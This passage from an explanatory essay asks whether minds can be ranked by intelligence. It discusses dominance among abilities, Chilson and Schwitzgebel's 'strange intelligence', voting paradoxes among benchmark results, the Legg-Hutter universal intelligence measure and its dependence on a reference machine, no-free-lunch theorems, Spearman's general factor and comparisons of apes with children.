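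The length of the list depends on who draws it up. They might count memory as one ability, or count memory for faces and memory for places separately. Kelly's squirrel beats people if remembering where one buried acorns is a separate ability, but perhaps not if the list includes only memory as a whole. If someone keeps dividing abilities, every mind will be best at something, such as remembering its own meals, and no mind will dominate another. At the other extreme, if "being capable" is the only ability on the list, any two minds can be ranked, but only because somebody has already decided how to combine everything that goes into it.

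Recalling one's own breakfast is easy to exclude from a list of abilities, because it depends on what a mind has had the chance to learn. For the other entries, splitting an ability in two matters only if some pair of minds would rank differently on the two parts. If whoever is better at adding even numbers is always better at adding odd ones, it makes no difference whether the list has one entry for addition or two. An ability could therefore be defined as any group of tasks on which all minds rank in the same order. But that order can be checked only for minds that somebody has tested, and a new kind of mind may do well on half of a group and badly on the other half.

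Ignoring small differences lets a mind rank above another despite being slightly worse at one thing, but it can make the ranking inconsistent. Suppose differences of one point don't count, and three minds score (10, 30), (11, 20) and (12, 10) on two abilities. The first ranks above the second, and the second above the third, because each scores one point lower on one ability and ten points higher on the other. But the first doesn't rank above the third, because it scores two points lower on one ability, and that difference counts.

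### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that machines are likely to have some abilities without others that accompany them in people. They oppose the "linear model", which places all intelligent beings at least roughly on one line, with narrow AI below humans and superintelligence above. They point out that even the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve faster and faster, presupposes this model, since a steep curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

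Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant" systems, which far exceed humans at some things and fall far below them at others. They add a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is *familiar* to the degree that it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mechanisms to do so. A *strange* intelligence has an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and may combine superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make, even within one subject. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider AI stranger than either.

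Strangeness measures how different a mind is from human minds, not whether it is more or less capable. It also depends on who "we" are. The two philosophers acknowledge this when they say that people in a rich industrial society will find a hunter-gatherer's intelligence less familiar than a neighbour's.

As an alternative to the linear model, Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Since there are vastly many of both, an intelligence has vastly many dimensions. To reduce these to one number, they say, somebody would have to sort every cognitive task into types, decide how much each type matters, score a system on each, and combine the scores into a total, which might be 3.56. The method might also include a rule that disastrous results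 on an important type lower the total. Somebody else could make different choices that were about as plausible and get a very different number, and nothing would make either number the correct one.

This is a good argument against a single correct number, but a weaker one against ranking. Two formulas can produce different scores for every mind and still rank two minds in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so that comparison is not arbitrary.

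They also argue that judging intelligence by the tasks and surroundings humans favour is unfair to other minds. People would fail in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust, and they can't detect electrical fields in water. But much of this reflects the limits of human bodies. A person on the sea floor would drown however intelligent she was, and people have worked out how to build submarines and instruments that measure electrical fields.

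Some of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's evidence comes from programs that label pictures. Researchers can make such a program mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no change. Critics have taken this as proof that these programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the interpretation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments indicated that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence.

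The two philosophers' point about IQ tests bears more directly on ranking. Language models can score above the human average, but a high score doesn't show that a model has the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people. That correlation is known from humans and may not hold for other minds. Other parts of their case are less convincing. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, but people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They also discuss human savants, some of whom can name the day of the week for any date across decades, but savants attract attention because they are exceptions to this pattern.

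Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as human minds and machines have different architectures. If so, no machine is likely to dominate humans. But a mind that works differently needn't be worse at anything. A calculator adds very differently from a person with an abacus, and the person does no better on any sum. Whether unevenness persists depends on how far machines' weakest abilities improve, and we can't tell that from the pictures or the IQ tests.

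### Weights for a purpose

The best answer to the charge of arbitrariness is that weights chosen for a stated purpose are not arbitrary for that purpose. Suppose one mind correctly answers 90 per cent of questions that need recall and 40 per cent of those that need reasoning, while another answers 50 and 70 per cent. A help desk that receives 800 recall questions and 200 reasoning questions a day will get 800 correct answers from the first mind and 540 from the second. If the proportions are reversed, it will get 500 from the first and 660 from the second. In each case the desk has a clear reason to prefer one mind, and the weights come from the mix of questions it receives.

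The purpose also provides the common measure that Kelly says is missing. Recall and reasoning have no shared unit in themselves, but at the help desk both produce correct answers, which anyone can count. Because the count has a true zero, the manager of the first desk can say that one mind is about one and a half times as useful there as the other.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept all of this, because they describe general intelligence as always relative to the goals and environments of interest. They reject a ranking that holds regardless of purpose, and the example of the two desks supports them, because it puts the same two minds in opposite orders. Anyone who claims that a machine is smarter than humans should therefore name a purpose, such as doing every job that people are paid for, or show that the machine is ahead for every purpose, which comes close to dominance. Some computer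 scientists have tried to avoid relying on human purposes by giving simpler environments more weight.

### Voting among tests

If people can't agree on how to weight the tests, they could treat each test as a vote and rank one mind above another if it did better on more of them. This would rank far more pairs than dominance does. It would also use only the order of the results, so nobody would have to decide how much a point on one test is worth in points on another.

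Unfortunately, majorities can run in a circle, as they do when three tests order three minds ABC, BCA and CAB. The French mathematician Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found exactly this pattern in published results for language models that had answered exam questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three of the models had these results:

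| | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Length of answer in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so ranking the models by who wins on most measures produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles among combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

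Cycles can occur in most subjects and still affect few comparisons. If three tests order three minds at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 1 in 18. Across all the sets of models and measures Gordienko and colleagues tried, 93.65 per cent of the majority rankings were consistent. With three measures of accuracy, every ranking was consistent, though these measures differed only in details such as how exactly an answer had to match the correct one. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the figure fell to 80.84 per cent. The efficiency measures, time and length, are also doubtful measures of intelligence, so these results are better evidence about majority voting than about how minds compare.

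Majority voting is hard to replace with something similar. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, when only the order of results counts, majority voting is the only rule that handles every possible set of results, treats all tests alike, treats all the things ranked alike, and breaks a tie whenever one test shifts in favour of one of them. They don't think tests of ability need equal treatment. Voters have a claim to fairness, but counting spatial reasoning less than memory is unfair to no one. However, giving tests unequal votes revives the dispute over weights, and it doesn't prevent cycles unless one test can outvote all the others combined.

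Another method is to average each mind's places on the tests. This always gives a consistent ranking, but adding another mind can change the order of those already ranked. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high-school world history this way, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously outranked, although no model's results had changed. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude-3-Opus down a place on speed. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects.

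Arrow's theorem shows that a cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. When each test only ranks the minds from best to worst, and there are at least three minds, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all of Arrow's conditions, and each of the familiar rules breaks one of them.

| Rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority of tests | The ranking can run in a circle |
| Average place | A third mind can reverse the order of two others |
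| Following the reasoning test alone | One test settles everything |
| Dominance | Many pairs have no order |

People who compare computer programs often want a total order anyway. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) is about programs that search for the best solution to a problem. It notes that most established methods for comparing them still aim for a total order despite the theorem, and it uses partial orders instead.

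Despite Arrow's theorem, some sets of test results do produce a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues describe several patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking when the number of tests is odd. In one of these, the minds can be lined up so that each test has a best position on the line, and results get worse the further a mind is from it in either direction. On questions about human ageing, for instance, two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5 fit this pattern. The newer GPT-4, at one end, was the most accurate; GPT-3.5, at the other, was the fastest; and the older GPT-4, in the middle, gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 beat each of the others on two of the three measures, so the order along the line isn't a ranking from worst to best.

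We can't assume that the abilities of all possible minds follow such a pattern, and even those of computer programs often don't. When Gordienko and colleagues used majority voting to compare models on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, only half the datasets gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other, but the rest didn't form an order. When no model beats all the others, the researchers suggest taking the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. This group was smaller than the full set of models on 18 of the remaining 19 datasets.

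If there are no ties, repeating this step with the remaining minds would sort them all into levels, with any that form a cycle sharing a level. But the levels would depend on which minds were included. If A beats B and they are on different levels, adding a mind that beats A and loses to B would put all three on the same level.

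## A mathematical score for every possible agent

Every single-number score described so far depends on which tests somebody chose and how they weighted them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid this by including every test a computer could run and weighting each by a general principle. They start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula gives each possible agent one number, which puts all of them in a total order. An agent's number doesn't depend on which other agents take the tests, so adding a third mind can't reverse the order of two others. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the formula either, because all the tests give rewards in the same unit.

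### Agents, environments and rewards

An *agent* is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever it interacts with. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a good agent always guesses one. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time, and an agent that learns from experience will change its guess to two.

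Rewards replace instructions, so the method works even for agents that share no language with the tester. A trainer who can't explain a trick to a dog can still teach it by giving it a biscuit when it gets the trick right.

Agents may also differ in how soon they do well. Suppose one earns a reward of 0.9 per turn from the start, while another earns 0.2 per turn during 80 turns of exploring and 1 per turn after that. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter let this trade-off depend on the environment. They allow only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1, and an agent's result in each is the total reward it can expect there. An environment can favor speed if most of its reward is available early.

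### Weights from the shortest program

A computer could simulate infinitely many environments, and if they all had the same weight, the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results would reproduce them.

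Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight. If *K*(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in it, then the agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1 in a million.

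Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, and it gives 58 for the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that also prefer the simplest explanation.

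*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that this biases the measure towards agents that do well in simple environments. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A brilliant doctor who was slow to notice simple patterns might score badly, because a hospital is a very complex environment and so adds little to the score.

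### From random choices to AIXI

Legg and Hutter compare several simple agents to check that the order makes sense. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because most environments contain some pattern it can use. It can't learn to alternate between two actions because it ignores its own last action, but an agent that remembers the last two turns can. Neither of these two agents learns to climb a playground slide if resting at the bottom gives a small reward now and climbing gives none until the ride down, but an agent that plans two steps ahead does.

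Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ranks below even the agent with the simple table because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

The highest score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the measure to picture a continuum from human-level machines up to AIXI. The report stresses that it doesn't use the score literally, and that AIXI performs best on average but not in every environment.

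It is unclear where people would rank. Legg and Hutter suspect that much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, and that people might not score very high compared with some machine learning programs.

The scale also has no useful zero. Some environments give the full reward whatever an agent does, and others give none, so no agent can score 0 or 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions that an agent that acts at random scores ½ if the weights are suitably symmetrical. On that version of the scale, an agent that scores 0.8 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 0.4, because the second does worse than chance.

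### Estimating a number nobody can compute

No program can calculate the score exactly, because the score depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in every case. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those may still be running, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever stop.

Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault in a definition. The mathematical definition of a random sequence has the same feature, and statisticians still test sequences for randomness by looking for particular patterns. Similarly, someone could estimate an agent's score by testing it in a sample of environments.

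Another approach is to change the measure of complexity. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the 1990s, counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes the complexity computable. Test-takers supply missing letters, as in some IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses language models as the machines that define complexity in a similar test. Of 107 valid questions, it could certify 51 with one model, 38 with another and 32 with a third.

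*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. Anyone can calculate that total, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, a choice the original formula was supposed to avoid. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, but warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

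### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a *reference machine*, a particular general-purpose computer with its own programming language. The choice of machine can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose there are only two environments, with shortest programs of 1 bit and 3 bits, so their weights are ½ and ⅛. Agent A earns 0.2 in the first and 0.9 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.4. B then has the higher weighted total, about 0.30 to A's 0.21. Another machine might swap the two program lengths, which would put A ahead, about 0.48 to 0.26.

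| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with lengths 1 and 3 | Score with lengths 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2125 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.2625 |

B leads on the first machine and A on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the order could change like this. They were partly reassured because any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to a shortest program. The weights on two machines therefore differ by at most a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists usually consider the choice of machine largely insignificant for this reason. But the factor can be enormous. The exchange in the table changed each length by only two bits, while a translator of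 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of machine can greatly change an agent's score. In one of their examples, a single environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the agent's first action there leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 for ever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 for ever. Whatever the agent does afterwards, its score is about 0.999 or 0.001. If AIXI's first action is the one that leads to hell, AIXI gets the low score. The machine can therefore be chosen so that AIXI scores as near to 0 as one likes while other agents score near 1. Similarly, for any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a machine that brings its score as close as one likes to the highest possible.

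AIXI also needs its own reference machine, which determines how much weight it gives each possible environment when choosing what to do. Leike and Hutter construct one that makes AIXI expect never to receive any more reward if it departs from some fixed rule. As long as AIXI follows the rule, it never tests this expectation and so never learns that it is false. It will depart from the rule only if it expects almost no reward from following it. For example, if the rule correctly predicts only every third digit in a string of 0s and 1s, AIXI will keep following it and get a third of the digits right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

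Ranking agents by dominance wouldn't avoid the problem, because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any two agents that ever act differently, there is an environment that leads both to the point where their actions differ and rewards only one of them from then on. A second environment does the same but rewards the other agent. A reference machine can therefore put either agent ahead by giving nearly all the weight to the environment that favors it.

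### Natural machines and the long run

A defender of the measure can insist on a natural machine, since nobody would choose machines as contrived as these to compare real agents. Legg and Joel Veness tried this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), using random programs from a very simple machine as environments. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine did not qualitatively change the results. They called this a single data point, but found it encouraging that it came from the first and only machine they had tried.

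The experiment shows that a sensible machine can give sensible results for agents whose order people already know. But a score would be most useful for agents that people can't otherwise rank, and two natural machines might rank those differently.

It is also hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to settle this by looking at how easily each machine can simulate the others, but proved that his method gives no answer. Leike and Hutter point out that requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine only moves the question to the choice of standard. The requirement may also exclude few machines. By their figures, a machine that makes AIXI obey a rule as long as it expects at least a thousandth of the full reward needs at most 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

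Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice, because the average needs a weight for each machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors that average in this way and finds that, if they include every general-purpose machine, they allow the same range of starting assumptions as without averaging.

Other defenders say that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), it matters only for predicting short sequences, and would hardly affect a predictor that started with all existing scientific knowledge. This is a good reply for prediction, because a forecaster sees the weather whether or not her forecast was right. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that, with bad starting weights, AIXI may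 never learn to act as well as it could.

Exploring more would help an agent overcome bad weights. Tor Lattimore designed an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. Leike and Hutter note that, to do this, it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

The long-run reply also doesn't address the problem with the score itself. Experience can change an agent's beliefs about its environment, but the weights in the formula stay fixed, so more evidence doesn't bring scores calculated using two different machines closer together. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

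### No free lunch

Replacing the unequal weights with equal ones would not help rank agents. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) summarizes the *no-free-lunch theorems* of David Wolpert and William Macready as showing that all algorithms perform equally well if every problem is equally likely.

Suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. There are eight such strings. An agent that always repeats the second digit is right about 000, 100, 011 and 111. An agent that always guesses the opposite is right about the other four. Any other rule also gets four right, because each pair of opening digits is followed by a 0 in one string and a 1 in another.

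Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, discuss a sharper version of the theorem, in which a finite set of equally likely problems produces a tie exactly when scrambling any problem in the set gives a problem that is also in the set. For example, if the task is to find the highest point on a map, a set that includes a map of a smooth hill must also include every map that rearranges the same heights. They think the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

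The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses the idea to argue against superintelligence in an essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017. He accepts that a superintelligent mind can be defined with the Legg-Hutter measure, but denies that anyone could build one. Even Einstein would score low, he says, because most possible problems are like spotting two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. Hoel concedes that the theorems cover all possible problems without weighting them by how likely they are. He therefore relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting a mind to some problems makes it worse at others.

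He argues mainly by analogy with a "superorganism" that is fitter than every other organism in that organism's own environment. It would have to divide faster than bacteria, hunt better than a pack of orcas and survive more than a tardigrade, a microscopic animal famous for its hardiness. He also cites research on programs that play computer games, in which no program did well at every game.

A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective rightly replied that the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that machines can be far faster than people even though the speed of light limits every machine. Hoel's analogy also has the same weakness as Kelly's argument from trade-offs, since a superhuman mind needn't beat every specialist. He gives no good reason to think that any limit lies near the human level. In a later update he acknowledged that single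 systems now do well at many tasks and said he expected human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thought true superintelligence impossible.

The usual reply to the no free lunch theorems is that the actual world is not a uniform draw from all possible worlds. In a uniform draw, nearly everything would be noise. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ. A saving of 21 bits would therefore occur at most about once in a million draws, while computers routinely shorten photographs by millions of bits.

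Wolpert has answered that abandoning the uniform distribution isn't enough, since a different one might favour either of two algorithms. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) agrees that any alternative should be justified, but says the uniform one needs justifying too. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) offers a justification for weights like Legg and Hutter's. If an unknown computer program generates the problems, it is reasonable to treat the possible programs alike, which favours problems with some structure over noise. This is a good reason to prefer simple environments, but it still requires choosing a programming language, so it doesn't settle which simple environments should count most.

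### Results without understanding

The score depends only on the rewards an agent obtains, so it can't distinguish a mind that sees an answer at once from one that works through a billion steps or looks it up. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a perfect conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that such a machine would be absurdly inefficient, but that they don't care as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. They respond to Searle's Chinese room in the same way, saying that understanding matters only if it affects performance.

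Leike and Hutter show that an agent using a table could even come close to the highest possible score. The table would list what AIXI would do up to a late enough step, and the agent would then repeat one action forever. This works because later rewards count for very little.

Legg and Hutter also leave out efficiency, the only thing Freitas's sentience quotient measures. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

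A successful choice isn't always an intelligent one, as Legg and Hutter illustrate with a game. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" He hands over the note only if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will say yes, but in this game the man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Under the formula, surviving this game raises that player's score, but the player loses more in the simpler games where saying yes keeps earning money.

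Averaging over environments removes most of the effect of luck, but it doesn't separate ability from willingness. An agent that plans as well as AIXI but tries to minimize its reward would get the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. Lem's Golem, which understood military strategy well enough to refuse to plan wars, would do badly in any environment that rewarded planning them.

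## What tests of people, animals and AI systems show

A single ranking of minds is more informative if minds that do well at one task usually do well at others. Psychologists have measured this tendency in people for more than a century, and researchers have since looked for it in animals and AI systems.

### Spearman's general factor

Two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 if they rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolchildren's performance in different subjects, and also tested how well they could tell musical notes apart. His figures for one boys' preparatory school include these correlations:

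| | French | English | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| English | | | 0.54 |

There is no obvious reason why boys who were good at Latin should also have had a good ear. Spearman's explanation was a *general factor*, or *g*, that contributes to every measure, along with something specific to each. If he was right, each measure has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the general factor, and the correlation between any two measures is the product of their loadings. To find the loading for Classics, one can multiply its correlations with French and English and divide by the correlation between French and English. The loadings for French and English cancel out, leaving the square of the one for Classics:

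0.83 × 0.78 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.97

The square root is about 0.98. Dividing the top row of the table by this gives loadings of 0.84 for French, 0.79 for English and 0.67 for pitch.

Three positive correlations will usually yield some set of loadings, so the loadings need to be tested against the two correlations that the calculation didn't use. They predict 0.57 for French and pitch, where Spearman found 0.65, and 0.53 for English and pitch, where he found 0.54. The fit is fair, but the test is small, with only four measures from one school.

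Squaring a measure's loading gives the share of its variation that the general factor accounts for. In this example, the average share is 69 per cent.

Psychologists now use larger sets of tests, and a computer finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. This sum, the *first principal component*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. If *n* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, its share is

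(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, their first principal component accounts for 46 per cent of the variance in standardised scores. It would account for 10 per cent even if the tests were unrelated, so the share means little without the number of tests.

### How much one score predicts

If the general factor accounts for half of the variation in a test's scores, and scores follow a bell curve, when two people are chosen at random, the one who ranks higher on the general factor will do better on that test three times out of four. This would help an employer choose between two strangers, but the employer would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

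Dominance between two random people is much rarer, with only a 2 in 11 chance that one outscores the other on all ten such tests. It becomes more likely as the gap between them on the general factor grows. If they are two standard deviations apart, the gap between an average person and someone near the top 2 per cent, the higher-scoring person on that factor has a 92 per cent chance of winning any given test and a 44 per cent chance of winning all ten.

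The general factor describes how people differ, so it leaves out whatever they have in common. Nearly every adult can speak a language, so that ability explains little of why some people do better on tests than others, though it may explain much of the difference between people and chimpanzees. The factor therefore doesn't measure how far people are above other animals, or how far another kind of mind might be above people.

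The size of the general factor also depends on who takes the tests. Mathematicians at a university all reason well, so they differ less in general ability than the public does, and their specific strengths will account for more of the variation in their scores.

### A faculty or a by-product

Spearman thought *g* was more than a statistic and reflected a kind of "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. If such a resource existed, a mind with more of it than any human might be better than people at everything.

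Scores on different tests can correlate even if no single ability contributes to all of them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test might draw on a different sample of many small, independent abilities. If there were 100 of these abilities and each test used 60 at random, any two tests would share about 36, and their scores would correlate at about 0.6.

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed another explanation, *mutualism*, in which mental processes help one another develop. For example, a large vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, and following arguments helps people learn words. The model uses equations from ecology that describe species that benefit from each other's presence.

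A simplified version has only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning. Each would grow to its own limit if left alone, and each also gains half of the level the other reaches. A child with limits of 6 for vocabulary and 3 for reasoning ends up at 10 and 8, because 10 is 6 plus half of 8, and 8 is 3 plus half of 10. If the vocabulary limit is 9 instead and the reasoning limit is still 3, the child ends up at 14 and 10, so reasoning is higher although its own limit has not changed. Among many children whose two limits vary equally and independently, the final levels would correlate at 0.8.

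In this model, *g* is more like a stock market index than like energy. The index rises when most share prices rise, but it doesn't cause them to rise.

Scores collected at a single time can't distinguish the theories, since very different accounts of *g* can predict the same correlations. Retesting people as they grow older is more useful. Mutualism predicts that, among children who start out equally good at reasoning, those with larger vocabularies will later improve more at reasoning. Researchers who retested several hundred teenagers and young adults found this kind of link, though their finding doesn't rule out that a common resource also plays a part.

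The choice between these explanations matters for ranking other minds, because mutualism gives no reason to expect abilities to rise together in a mind that didn't develop as a child does, such as a program whose engineers built its parts separately.

### Apes and two-year-olds

In the best-known comparison of human and ape abilities, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying somebody's solution to a problem or using a pointing gesture to find food.

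On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent right and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right and both species of ape about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from others, which appear early and allow children to acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on the physical tasks too.

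The Los Angeles Times' *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps* reports Herrmann's view that people need these social skills to acquire language and mathematics. Her explanation resembles mutualism, in that an advantage in one area eventually leads to advantages in many others. A ten-year-old would presumably beat the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too, but the test was meant to assess children before schooling had much effect on their abilities.

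The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the conditions were unequal because the children, unlike the apes, dealt with an experimenter of their own species. This could explain some of the gap on the social tasks, where reading the experimenter's behaviour mattered most. It explains less about the physical tasks, on which chimpanzees did as well as children despite the same disadvantage.

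Herrmann and colleagues argued against a single general ability, but their averages put the three groups in a consistent order. The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and beat them on social ones, while the chimpanzees beat the orangutans on physical tasks and were about level with them on social ones. A ranking can therefore be consistent without reflecting a single ability. With only two averages, however, one group can easily match or beat another on both, and comparing the groups on each of the 16 tasks would be a much stricter test.

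### Ayumu's memory for numerals

Ayumu, a chimpanzee, seemed to be a clear case of an animal beating people at a mental task. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) tested six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring, who had learned the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they covered.

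Ayumu did this correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and none of the nine people who tried came close. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees had a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

However, the people had not practised, while Ayumu had been through many sessions. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson objected to this in Science in 2010, in a passage that Collins quotes in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*. Two groups of researchers then repeated the comparison after having people practise. In the first, two people became about as accurate as Ayumu. In the second, two university students substantially outperformed him.

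The later results remove the evidence that chimpanzees are better at this task, but four people are too few to show how most people would do after training. It is also unclear what would count as equal practice. Ayumu had more experience with the screen, but the students had used numerals since early childhood.

If trained people can match Ayumu on the numerals, people and chimpanzees are not the good example of incomparable minds that they seemed to be before these corrections. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), a review of the research, had set the young chimpanzees' success with numerals beside their poorer results on imitation and on matching information from different senses. Other apparent cases of animals outdoing people at a mental task are also doubtful until someone has trained people on the task, although a person would probably need a great deal of training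 to remember as many hiding places as Kelly's squirrel.

### General factors within and across species

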